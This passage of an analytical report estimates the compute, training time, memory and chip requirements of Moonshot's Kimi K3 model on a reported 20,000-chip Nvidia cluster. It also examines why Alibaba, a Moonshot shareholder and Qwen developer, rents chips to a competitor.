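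The formula counts only activated parameters because an expert that doesn't process a token doesn't contribute to the prediction and so isn't corrected by it. Using all 2.78 trillion parameters would make the estimate 27 times too high, giving more than a year instead of 16 days on 20,000 H200s. Moonshot's figure of 104.2 billion activated parameters is reliable. Tim Rots, a programmer who rebuilt K3's architecture from Moonshot's published description, counted 104.1 billion.

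The number of tokens is much less certain. Moonshot doesn't give it in the abstract of its technical report, and neither codepointer nor *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mentions it. Outsiders can't count the tokens because Moonshot published its method of collecting the training data but not the data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Until someone cites a figure from Moonshot, the best substitute is a set of scenarios based on its earlier models.

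| Scenario | Training tokens | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | The same amount as Kimi K2 |
| Middle | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Roughly K2 and K2.5 together |
| High | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The same ratio of tokens to activated parameters as K2 |

The middle scenario is based on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company made the model by continuing to train K2 on text and images together. The reference site AgentWiki puts this additional training at 15 trillion tokens, which brings the total, including K2's original training, to about 30 trillion. K3 also handles images, and Moonshot would have had little reason to train a much larger model on less data than its predecessor.

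The low scenario is probably too low for another reason. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that developers of open models have put too little into bigger models and more data, compared with later stages such as reinforcement learning. A company that believed this would be unlikely to keep its training data at the July 2025 level of 15.5 trillion tokens. Still, that amount would not be unusual for a 2026 model. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training a model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and says the same text would come to more than 15 trillion if it were split into tokens the way other open models do it. Token counts from different companies can therefore differ by a fifth or more for identical data.

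Training K3 would have taken between two and eight times as much computation as training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that unsettled stock markets in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, puts R1's training at 4 × 10^24 FLOP in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### From arithmetic to days

The training time is the training compute divided by the cluster's speed. At their peak, 20,000 H200s perform 1.98 × 10^19 FLOP a second. No training run stays near that speed for long, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 35 percent utilisation, the cluster would perform about 6.9 × 10^18 useful FLOP a second, and the low scenario would take 1.4 million seconds, or 16 days.

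The table shows the training time in days for 20,000 chips at four levels of utilisation. H100s and H800s share rows with H200s because all three have the same peak speed.

| Chips and tokens | 15% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 or H200, 15.5 trillion | 38 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| H100, H800 or H200, 30 trillion | 73 | 44 | 31 | 22 |
| H100, H800 or H200, 50 trillion | 122 | 73 | 52 | 37 |
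| H20, 15.5 trillion | 253 | 152 | 108 | 76 |
| H20, 30 trillion | 489 | 293 | 210 | 147 |
| H20, 50 trillion | 815 | 489 | 349 | 244 |

Moonshot has not published its utilisation for K3, so 35 percent is an assumption, and a fairly optimistic one. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for Chinese companies that train on H800s. They chose a lower range than Epoch AI usually does, partly because the H800 has slower links. The 35 percent figure is more plausible for H200s.

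K3's design also affects how fast the chips can train it. A Hopper chip reaches 990 trillion FLOP a second only in its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers. Its general-purpose circuits reach about 67 trillion at higher precision. Most of K3's layers keep a running memory, and updating it one token at a time would give the tensor cores too little work. Moonshot's software therefore processes tokens in blocks of 16. On a text of a million tokens, it updates the memory 62,500 times instead of a million, with the same result.

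An earlier version of this design still did some of the work within each block on the slower circuits, because certain numbers could grow too large for the 16-bit format. Moonshot fixed that by limiting how fast the memory can fade. In their research notes on K3, Diogenes and Oratis credit the change with "an order of magnitude of hardware utilization". That can only refer to the affected operations, since a tenfold gain for the entire model would mean Moonshot had previously been using less than a tenth of each chip's capacity.

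The formula also leaves out some arithmetic, most of it in the 24 ordinary attention layers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. Moonshot trained K3 in four steps, on texts of up to 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and then a million tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the comparisons add about 2 percent to the formula's answer. They add about a fifth at 64,000 and three-quarters at 256,000. At a million, they take roughly three times as much arithmetic as everything the formula counts.

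These figures are the most the comparisons could add. Most documents are far shorter than a million tokens, and when Moonshot packs several into one sequence, the model doesn't compare tokens from different documents. Developers also normally do most training on short texts. If 5 percent of K3's tokens were in sequences of a million tokens, the total arithmetic would rise by about 15 percent, adding two to eight days on H200s at 35 percent utilisation. The layers with a running memory add less than half a percent at any length. If Moonshot had used ordinary attention in all 93 layers, the comparisons in the longest texts would have taken almost twelve times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model.

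Chips also do some calculations twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all would take too much memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. Developers normally count only the 6 when they calculate utilisation, so the repeated work shows up as lower utilisation, which the left-hand columns of the table already cover.

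The training times could fall by up to half if Moonshot did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, although its engineers had decided against that for K2.

### How little memory the training needs

K3's size might suggest that it needed a huge cluster just to hold it. It didn't. During training, each of the 2.78 trillion parameters takes up about 12 to 14 bytes, several times more than in the finished model:

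- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter, in 16-bit format
- 4 bytes for its gradient, the number that tells the software which way to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that very small changes don't disappear in rounding
- 2 to 4 bytes for a running average of earlier gradients

The last item is small because Moonshot uses a training method called Muon, which keeps one such average per parameter instead of the two kept by Adam, the most common method. All parameters take up memory, including those in experts that no token is using.

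The total is 33 to 39 terabytes. Twenty thousand H200s have about 2.8 petabytes of memory, more than 70 times that total. One full set of these numbers would fit on 240 to 280 H200s, but Moonshot would need more chips than that because the intermediate results for the backward pass also take up memory. According to Rots's account of the technical report, Moonshot saves some GPU memory by keeping part of the gradients in the servers' ordinary memory.

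Developers have trained fairly large models on small clusters. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a South Korean government programme, describes a 688-billion-parameter model planned around 512 Blackwell B200 chips and about 70 days of training. At 16-bit arithmetic, those chips are roughly equal to 1,200 H200s. They could also have held K3 in memory, but at 35 percent utilisation they would have needed about nine months to train it even in the low scenario. Moonshot therefore needed a large cluster to finish K3 in a reasonable time, rather than to fit the model in memory.

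### Dividing the work among the chips

Twenty thousand chips can train a model in 16 days only if they all work on it at once, so developers combine several ways of dividing the work. The simplest is to run many copies of the model side by side. Each copy processes different text, and averaging the gradients across copies after every step keeps them identical. If Moonshot spread each copy of K3 over 512 chips, 20,000 chips would hold 39 copies.

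Within each copy of the model, different groups of chips handle different layers. For K2, Moonshot used 16 groups of 16 chips, and each group passed its results to the next. This is harder with K3. In an ordinary model, each layer uses only the output of the layer before it, but K3's layers can also use the output of much earlier ones, so the later groups need results from many of the groups before them.

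In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) explain how Moonshot limits this traffic. The data passes through the line of groups several times because each group holds several separate sets of layers. Chips keep the earlier results they receive on the first pass, so on later passes they need only the new ones. With 16 groups and four passes, the article's formulas give 888 units of traffic, compared with 2,016 if everything were sent again. The remaining overhead is about 4 percent.

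Very long texts must also be split among several chips. Each chip processes one section and passes on the running memory at the end of it. Because that memory has a fixed size, the chips exchange the same small amount of data however long the sections are.

#### Why experts strain the links

The heaviest traffic comes from the experts. In each of K3's 92 expert layers, a token's data goes to 16 experts and their results come back. Each transfer, in either direction, carries 3,584 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 7 kilobytes. That adds up to as much as 229 kilobytes per layer, or 21 megabytes for the whole model. The backward pass doubles this, so training on a single token can send 42 megabytes across the links.

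In the low scenario, if all this data had to cross the network between servers at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, 20,000 chips would need 7.6 days to send it. The arithmetic would take them 5.7 days at peak speed. A 16-day run is possible, but only if the chips send data and calculate at the same time.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for how well a chip can do that. It compares the time an expert layer spends on communication with the time it spends on calculation:

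communication time ÷ calculation time = (P × F) ÷ (6 × m × B) × (1 − 1/E)

P is the number of bytes sent out and back for each number in a token's data, which is 4 for 16-bit numbers. F is the chip's speed in FLOP a second, and B is the speed of its links in bytes a second. E is the number of chips that share the experts, and m is the inner width of each expert, which is 3,072 for K3. The last factor accounts for tokens that are already on the right chip. A result above 1 means the chip can't finish all its communication during the experts' arithmetic.

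For H200s that exchange data over the network, the ratio is about 4 at peak speed. Inside a server, where the links are nine times as fast, it falls to about 0.4. The H800's slower links raise that to about 0.9, which leaves barely enough time. A ratio of 4 would not make training impossible, because other parts of the model can also calculate while the data travels, but it is a good reason to keep as much of the traffic as possible inside the servers.

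H20s look much better by this measure. They calculate at less than a sixth of the H200's speed but have the same network connections, so their ratio is only about 0.6 even between servers. An H20 cluster would spend less of its time waiting and might well reach higher utilisation than an H200 cluster. At 50 percent utilisation, 20,000 H20s could finish the low scenario in 76 days and the middle one in 147. The H20 is still much slower, but comparing both chips at 35 percent probably exaggerates the gap.

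Nvidia describes the same difficulty in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese mixture-of-experts model, where communication could take more than half of the training time without special software. Its engineers also point to "hot experts", which receive far more tokens than the rest. If the busiest chip in a group receives 50 percent more tokens than average, the others have to wait for it, so the layer takes about 50 percent longer and the group loses a third of its potential work.

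#### How Moonshot balances the load

Moonshot's router adjusts its scores after every step to even out the load over time, but the load in any one step can still be uneven. According to the description of *MoonEP*, Moonshot's program for handling this remaining imbalance, the program checks where the router has just sent the tokens, finds the chips with too many, and puts temporary copies of their busiest experts on chips with too few. The original and the copy then share the tokens. In the backward pass, MoonEP adds the copy's gradients to the original's so that the two stay identical.

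If every chip in a group starts with 1,000 tokens and each token goes to 16 experts, every chip processes exactly 16,000 pieces of work, however the router assigns the tokens. Moonshot also proved that this even split is always possible. With 896 experts on 8 chips, no chip needs space for more than 112 temporary copies, and according to codepointer each chip reserves space for only a few. Copying an expert is quick compared with making a whole group wait. An expert has about 33 million parameters, or 66 megabytes, and an H200 can receive that much from another chip in its server in about 0.15 milliseconds.

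An even load also makes memory use predictable. Other programs have to set aside enough memory for every token to go to the same chip, which in a group of 8 is eight times the average amount. MoonEP always needs the same amount, so the chips can start calculating without first reporting how many tokens they received.

MoonEP also sends a token to each chip only once, even when several of the token's 16 experts are on that chip, and makes the extra copies on arrival. In a group of 8 chips with random routing, a token's experts would be on about 7 different chips, so this would cut outgoing traffic by more than half. codepointer says the transfers run over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, which joins 8 chips in an ordinary Hopper server.

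None of this reduces the amount of computation in the formula, but it helps a cluster reach 35 percent instead of 15, which in the middle scenario shortens training from 73 days to 31. K3 also needs suitable software to train efficiently. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), of the AI company Applied Compute, report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that they had to redesign parts of their own system before they could train the published model efficiently. They describe the stress on their training, communication and storage systems as "extraordinary".

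### What else Moonshot needs chips for

The estimates so far cover a single successful run. Developers often have to repeat part of a run because a chip fails, or because the model's errors suddenly jump and they have to return to an earlier saved version. *Kimi K2* reports no such jumps during all of K2's pre-training, but Moonshot has not said how smoothly K3's went. If repairs and repeated work took up a tenth of the cluster's time, a 31-day run would take about 34 days.

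#### Experiments

Experiments probably take far more computing time than failures do. Before a company starts an expensive run, it tries out designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and it trains some models it never releases. Moonshot, for example, tested K3's running-memory layers in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, in October 2025.

Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research spending on computing went to the final training of the models they released. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from documents that both published before going public in January 2026. They then estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted that to dollars, assuming one chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

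| Company | Period of spending | Research spending on computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are rough. The estimate for one video model makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's final training compute, and it could plausibly be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share would be about 12 percent, close to those of the other two. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they would make up a smaller share of FLOP.

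Money is the better measure of whether Moonshot had enough chips, because a company pays for idle chips as well as busy ones. If Moonshot had used 20,000 H200s only for research for a year and divided their time as these companies did, it would have had 35 to 82 days for final training runs. K3's pre-training would fit into that time at any utilisation above about 16 percent in the low scenario, and at 35 percent in the middle scenario. With H20s at 35 percent utilisation, even the low scenario would take 108 days, more than the 82 days that the largest share allows.

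Moonshot may not have followed the same pattern. It could have spent less on experiments by learning from other companies' publications, and it had worked out parts of K3's design on smaller models. Epoch AI doubts that learning from others saves much, because MiniMax and Z.ai could do the same and still spent most of their research budgets on experiments. But the comparison covers only three companies, so Moonshot could easily fall outside the range.

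#### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three kinds of task (general, coding and agentic, meaning work in which the model uses tools over many steps) and three levels of effort. It then trained a final model to combine their abilities. The final model wrote its own answers, and the version trained for that kind of task scored them token by token.

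The models attempted many of these tasks in 51 million virtual computers, known as sandboxes. These run on ordinary processors, and most do very little computing. A sandbox can spend about 98 percent of its time waiting for the model to decide what to do next. Moonshot's software can save and suspend a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, so a waiting sandbox takes up no processor time or memory.

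The GPUs work during those waits, when the model generates text. How much work they did depends on the length of the attempts, which we can't tell from the number of sandboxes. If each sandbox ran one attempt of 50,000 tokens, the models would have written 2.6 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per activated parameter, and training on it takes another 6, so the total would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the pre-training compute in the low scenario.

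Reinforcement learning would take more than a fifth of the time, though, because chips generate text inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 10 percent, which both ranges include, 20,000 H200s would need 12 or 13 days. They would need less than three days if each attempt were 10,000 tokens long, and about 50 days if each were 200,000. Some of the sandboxes were also used only for testing, or were copies in which Moonshot's software judged an attempt without disturbing the original. Reinforcement learning could therefore have added little to K3's training time or taken as long as pre-training.

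Moonshot also took steps to keep its chips busy at this stage. Attempts differ greatly in length, and a few very long ones can hold up the rest. Moonshot therefore stopped generating once a set share of the attempts was complete, trained on those, and continued the unfinished ones in the next round.

Reinforcement learning depends much less on a single, tightly connected cluster than pre-training does. Moonshot could train the nine versions on separate groups of chips, and even its experiments with million-token texts fitted on a few hundred GPUs at a time. Alibaba's 20,000 chips would therefore have been useful for this stage even if they were spread over several data centres.

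#### Serving users

Once K3 was public, serving customers also required chips. SemiAnalysis measured K3's speed using recordings of real coding sessions, in which a model repeatedly edits files and runs programs for a user. Chen and colleagues report a median of 65 turns per session and 142,000 tokens of input per turn, but only 444 tokens of output. Nearly all of that input repeats earlier turns, so a server can save its work and reuse it. In Moonshot's example, a request adds 4,000 tokens to an existing 400,000. The server processes only the new tokens if the saved work is still in memory, but otherwise it has to process the whole text, about a hundred times as much.

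Memory for this saved work runs out quickly. A server with eight B300 chips, which have much more memory than any Hopper chip, had room for 3.25 million tokens alongside the model. Its output stopped rising beyond about eight simultaneous sessions, or roughly one per chip. Past that point, it could reuse less than 10 percent of the input, compared with a theoretical 95 percent. These measurements date from the first days after the release, and better software has probably improved on them, but they help explain how a company with tens of thousands of chips could run out of capacity within three days of a launch.

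Hopper chips are less suited to running K3. An essay on longform.social argued before K3 came out that Chinese companies' best servers for running models, with eight H200s and 1.128 terabytes of memory, could only run models of up to about a trillion parameters economically. K3's files alone exceed that memory, so each copy that serves users on Hopper chips needs at least two such servers. The limit was not absolute, since Moonshot released K3 anyway and recommends spreading it over many more chips.

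### What a cluster of 20,000 chips implies

Epoch AI treats three months as a typical length for a training run. To finish K3's pre-training in 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, Moonshot would have needed about 3,600 H200s in the low scenario, 7,000 in the middle one and 12,000 in the high one. If Alibaba supplied H200s, or the equally fast H100s or H800s, Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 on part of the cluster and used the rest for experiments or serving its older models.

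With H20s, the same deadline would require 24,000 chips in the low scenario and 47,000 in the middle one. Moonshot could still have used 20,000 H20s for a longer run, which would have taken 210 days in the middle scenario. But K3 came out in July, less than six months after K2.5, and Moonshot also had to fit in reinforcement learning before the release. The run would have had to start well before K2.5 was finished. That is possible, since companies often develop two models at once, but it is unlikely that all of K3's training happened on an H20 cluster. If the chips do turn out to be H20s, it becomes more likely that Moonshot trained K3 largely on other chips and used Alibaba's mainly to run its models.

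If the chips are H200s, they were fast enough to train K3, but that doesn't show Moonshot used them. Any other cluster of several thousand comparable chips could have done the same, including the Blackwell systems that Ferreira described. Nothing in K3's size, design or release date requires exactly 20,000 Hopper chips. Moonshot could settle much of this by publishing the number of training tokens and the total chip-hours, which developers sometimes include in technical reports. Dividing the compute, estimated from the tokens, by the chip-hours would give the average speed of each chip. If that were above 148 trillion FLOP a second, the H20's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, H20s could not have done the training alone unless Moonshot had switched to 8-bit arithmetic.

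## Why does Alibaba supply a company that competes with its own models?

Alibaba's cloud business earns money when Moonshot uses more computing power, and Alibaba's shares in Moonshot become more valuable when Kimi does well. The shares are probably worth much more to Alibaba than the rent for the chips, which helps explain why it supplies a company whose models compete with Qwen.

### Alibaba's stake

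Alibaba invested about $800 million in Moonshot for roughly 36 percent of the company in the fiscal year ending March 2024, according to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report*. It bought preferred stock, whose owners usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails. Most of the investment probably came in February 2024, when Alibaba led a $1 billion funding round at a valuation of $2.5 billion. At that valuation, $800 million would have bought only 32 percent, so Alibaba may have acquired some of its shares earlier at a lower price.

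The 36 percent figure is now out of date. When a company sells new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller part of it unless they buy enough of the new ones. Alibaba joined several of Moonshot's later funding rounds but did not disclose how much it spent (Chen 2026, *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba's strategic investments are paying off*). The table combines figures from The Next Web's *Moonshot AI's $20bn valuation seals one of China's fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) and *Moonshot AI*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

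| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Alibaba's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Led the round |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | about $3.3 billion | Probably invested |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | Invested |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | over $20 billion | Not known |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Not known |

These figures allow a rough estimate of Alibaba's stake if it had bought nothing after the first round. The $300 million of new shares in mid-2024 made up about 9 percent of the company, which would have cut Alibaba's stake from 36 to just under 33 percent. The other rounds in the table would have reduced it to about 23 percent. Moonshot also sold shares that the table leaves out. The Next Web puts its total fundraising in the six months to early May at $3.9 billion, $1.4 billion more than the December and May rounds together.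 Those extra shares would have left Alibaba with about 18 to 22 percent, depending on their price.

Alibaba's true stake is probably higher, because it bought shares in at least some of the later rounds. It could be lower if Alibaba sold any shares, or if Moonshot issued many to employees. By September Moonshot was raising more money at a valuation of $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), so the percentage has probably changed again.

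China's company register has not made Alibaba's exact stake in Moonshot clear. 格隆汇's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026), a short notice based on the register, names Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and a Shenzhen investment fund among Moonshot's shareholders. It gives no percentages and doesn't mention Alibaba, but the list is incomplete. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* explains that Moonshot had also been replacing its overseas holding company with a new ownership structure. If the planned listing goes ahead, the prospectus should give Alibaba's stake.

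### Paying for shares with computing power

Alibaba may have paid for part of its stake in Moonshot with computing power. People with knowledge of Alibaba's investments in Chinese model developers told 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service, that Alibaba provided part of the money as computing power and required the companies to use its cloud (*76亿押注长鑫，阿里投资之变*, July 2026). They did not give the amount or describe Moonshot's terms separately. Tencent competes with Alibaba and has also invested in Moonshot, so its news service is not a disinterested source. 新立场's opinion column *一把爆赚千亿，阿里投遍AI，能否再造阿里系* (2026) repeats the claim but credits it to 腾讯科技, so it adds no independent evidence.

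Such payments are usually cloud credits, which a start-up can spend only on the investor's cloud. Suppose an investor receives $100 million of shares for $60 million in cash and $40 million in credits. The start-up uses the credits to train its models, and the investor can record revenue as it provides the service, although it receives no new cash. If the service costs the investor $25 million to provide, it has paid only $85 million for shares worth $100 million. It has also gained a customer whose software and data are now on its cloud, which makes switching harder.

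A start-up can spend a cash investment on Alibaba's cloud, but it can also spend the money elsewhere, which credits don't allow. One person close to Alibaba's investments told 腾讯科技 that investing through credits resembles an older practice, in which Chinese internet companies paid for part of their stakes in apps by sending users to them.

The original credits probably don't cover the whole agreement for 20,000 chips. If half of Alibaba's $800 million had been credits, they would have paid for about 14 months of a cluster that size at $2 per chip-hour. Moonshot was already training large models in 2024 and 2025, so it had probably spent many of its credits before K3. Unless Alibaba provided more credits in later rounds, Moonshot is probably paying for at least part of the cluster in cash.

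### What the chips may cost

Twenty thousand chips running for a year provide about 175 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese companies, the agreement would cost Moonshot between $263 million and $526 million a year, or $350 million at $2 an hour.

The real price could easily be outside that range. Cloud companies often give discounts to large customers that make long commitments, and Alibaba has an extra reason to give one to Moonshot because it owns part of the company. But Nvidia chips are scarce in China, which tends to raise their price. H20s should cost less than H200s, at least for training.

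Even at the lowest estimate of $350 million, Moonshot could not have paid for this cluster from sales alone in the spring. Its annual recurring revenue, which is usually a month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, rose from $100 million at the start of March to over $200 million at the end of April, according to The Next Web. The lowest estimate is up to 1.75 times the April figure, before the cost of staff or any other chips. Revenue has probably grown since K3's launch.

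Moonshot could afford the cluster with its investors' money. The company raised about $7.4 billion between November 2025 and July 2026, so $350 million would be less than 5 percent of its recent funding. The July round alone could pay for the cluster for ten years. Even the lowest estimate is more than MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on computing for research in the years that Denain and Wu studied, a year or so earlier. Spending more than they did is plausible for the developer of a much bigger model.

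For Alibaba, $350 million a year is a small amount. Its cloud division had revenue of 61 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Moonshot's quarterly payments would be just under 1 percent of that, and about 3 percent of the division's revenue from AI products.

Alibaba's share price rose far more after Bloomberg's report than the agreement could justify. At one point on 3 August the shares were up 6.24 percent at HK$124.3, according to 财闻's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026). Alibaba had about 19 billion shares, so the rise added more than $17 billion to its market value, equal to about 50 years of rent at $350 million a year. Investors may have seen the agreement as a sign of wider demand for Alibaba's cloud, or the shares may have risen mainly for other reasons.

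### What Alibaba gains

The rent would bring Alibaba only a modest profit. Its cloud division had a profit margin of 14.5 percent in the September quarter, according to *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026). At that margin, $350 million of revenue would produce about $51 million of profit a year.

Alibaba's stake could easily gain more than that. If Alibaba owned 20 percent of Moonshot, its stake would have been worth $7 billion at July's valuation, and a 5 percent rise would have added $350 million, as much as a year's rent before costs. Alibaba would have to sell shares to turn that gain into cash, and a 5 percent fall would have caused an equal loss. But if more chips help Moonshot release a better model or keep its customers, Alibaba benefits as a shareholder even when it makes little money as a supplier.

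Customers such as Moonshot also help Alibaba pay for its data centres. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion, on capital investment in the September quarter, and 34.5 billion yuan more flowed out of the company than came in. According to 许's *阿里配股后股价下跌，野村：稀释不足4%维持买入，债市太贵是选择配股主因*, Alibaba's managers expect to recover new spending on AI infrastructure within three years, with help from customers' advance payments. 陈 reports that these payments rose in the September quarter. No source reports that Moonshot paid in advance, but a start-up that has just raised billions of dollars could afford to.

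新立场 describes Alibaba's investments as a hedge. Alibaba keeps the revenue if Qwen wins, but it would also benefit from Kimi's success because it owns part of Moonshot. Either way, its cloud can earn money from the growing demand for computing power. Alibaba took the same approach with other developers, investing in five of China's leading model start-ups in 2023 and 2024. According to 腾讯科技, all five were potential competitors of Qwen and customers of Alibaba Cloud. The hedge was incomplete because Alibaba had no stake in DeepSeek.

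Alibaba has not linked its recent growth to Moonshot. In its September-quarter results, it attributed part of its cloud growth to AI laboratories that train and run models, but the laboratories are not named in Chen's account of the results. Alibaba also reported 73.3 billion yuan of net interest and investment income, mainly because its shareholdings had risen in value. Its stake in Moonshot may have contributed, as may its stake in CXMT, a memory-chip maker that listed in July. Chen valued the CXMT stake at more than 140 billion yuan the day after the listing.

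### The cost to Qwen

Earlier in 2026, Alibaba put its cloud and chip businesses into one division and its model laboratories and Qwen apps into another. Rent from Moonshot increases the cloud division's revenue, while the Qwen division has to compete with Moonshot's models. In the September quarter, the cloud division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, and the Qwen division lost 10.5 billion.

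This helps explain the disappointment that Bloomberg reported among some Alibaba employees. According to Rooprai, Kimi had overtaken Qwen on key performance measures although the two teams had similar resources for training. The comparison must concern training alone, because Moonshot's smaller business would have needed far less money to serve its users at the time. Alibaba's Qwen division lost about $1.6 billion in the September quarter, more than four years of rent at $350 million a year, partly because running the Qwen app had become more expensive.

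Rooprai doesn't identify the performance measures or the Qwen model. In the week that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers, Alibaba released a preview of a newer model, Qwen3.8-Max, in several of its products, including the coding tool Qoder. In September it released Qwen4-Max, which it designed to handle long tasks and several kinds of media better. K3's lead in July therefore doesn't show that Moonshot has stayed ahead, especially since both companies have replaced the models they had then.

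Alibaba also gives up using the chips itself. Twenty thousand H200s could pre-train a model of K3's size in a few weeks, so they would be useful to the Qwen team. The loss is smaller if Alibaba had spare capacity, or if the chips are H20s that it needed less for training. Alibaba can move some of its work to chips from its subsidiary T-Head, which had shipped more than 500,000 of its earlier AI chips by August. That month Alibaba Cloud introduced a system of newer T-Head chips that can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

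Refusing to supply Moonshot would not necessarily have helped Qwen, because a competitor might have supplied it instead. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a cloud business called Volcano Engine, which processed 49.5 percent of the text that models handled on China's public clouds in 2025, compared with Alibaba's 27 percent. Tencent also rents out computing power and already owns part of Moonshot. It is unclear whether any competitor could have spared 20,000 Nvidia chips. If none could, a refusal would have slowed Moonshot down, but it would also have reduced the value of Alibaba's shares in Moonshot.

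Alibaba has already missed a large gain by trying to control a company it invested in. In 2014 it told Meituan, the delivery company, to stop accepting Tencent's payment service, and Meituan's founder refused. Alibaba then sold its stake of about 7 percent for roughly $900 million in 2015 and 2016. 腾讯科技 calculates that those shares would have been worth more than 150 billion yuan, or about $22 billion, at Meituan's peak. With Moonshot, Alibaba has let Tencent invest and does not take part in running the company. Meituan led Moonshot's funding round in May 2026.

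As chips become scarcer, Alibaba may more often have to choose between supplying its Qwen team and supplying paying customers such as Moonshot. In November its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that new export rules around the world would affect Alibaba's products in 2027 and that the company might scale back its long-term plans for computing capacity. He expected cloud revenue to grow 30 to 45 percent in 2027, compared with 53 percent in the September quarter.

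### What Moonshot gains and risks

Moonshot gets Nvidia chips that it would have found very hard to buy itself, and it can start using them without building a data centre. Renting also lets it switch to newer chips when the agreement ends, although it then has no chips to keep or sell.

Moonshot depends on a competitor for an important part of its computing power. Alibaba can affect Moonshot's costs through the price it charges, and it may be able to decide whether Moonshot gets more chips when demand rises. It also knows how much capacity Moonshot rents, which could reveal when a large training run is under way. Some of these risks depend on the contract, which neither company has published.

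Moonshot ran short of computing power after K3's launch, and users who could not subscribe to Kimi that week could try Alibaba's new Qwen preview instead. Alibaba therefore stood to gain from the shortage as a competitor, but as a supplier it could gain by renting Moonshot more chips. There is no evidence that Alibaba held chips back.

Moonshot has some protection against pressure from Alibaba. It has plenty of money from other investors, and Alibaba would damage its own investment if it cut off the chips. According to China Money Network, Moonshot was also discussing revenue-sharing agreements in September with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to run Kimi on their clouds. These agreements would let Moonshot earn money from customers without using its own chips to serve them, but it would still need clusters for training.

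### How American investor-suppliers differ

Microsoft's backing of OpenAI and Amazon's of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. According to 腾讯科技, both companies provided part of their investment as computing power. The start-ups got scarce chips, and the cloud companies got a very large customer and a stake in a leading developer.

Alibaba's relationship with Moonshot is more like Google's with Anthropic than Microsoft's with OpenAI. Google invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, even though its own Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft built much of its AI business on OpenAI's models, so for years OpenAI's progress improved Microsoft's own products.

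The comparison is weakest for chip supply. American cloud companies face shortages too, but their government does not stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with chips they designed themselves, so they depend less on Nvidia. Alibaba might not be able to replace the Nvidia chips it reportedly supplied to Moonshot.

The American companies also have far more money to spend. 腾讯科技 puts planned 2026 capital investment at about $200 billion for Amazon and $175 billion to $185 billion for Google. Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan, or about $19 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. A company with about ten times the budget can more easily supply both a competitor and its own researchers.

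Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not do for their leading models. Alibaba Cloud could offer K3 to customers from the day the weights came out, but so could other cloud companies, subject to the licence. Alibaba's investment therefore gives it no exclusive right to sell access to the model, so it benefits more from Moonshot's need for training chips.

### The criticism that such deals are circular

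Critics call these arrangements circular because the investor's money can return to it as revenue. The investor gives a start-up cash or credits, the start-up spends them on the investor's cloud, and the investor reports higher sales. Those sales may raise the investor's share price, while access to more chips helps the start-up raise money at a higher valuation. The investor can then also report a gain on its stake. This can all happen before the start-up has earned much from its own customers.

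Defenders reply that Moonshot used the computing power to build models that people pay for. A start-up that needs chips before it has much revenue has to get the money from investors. A cloud company is a natural investor because it understands the demand for computing and already owns the equipment. If the models sell well, the start-up can eventually pay its bills from revenue.

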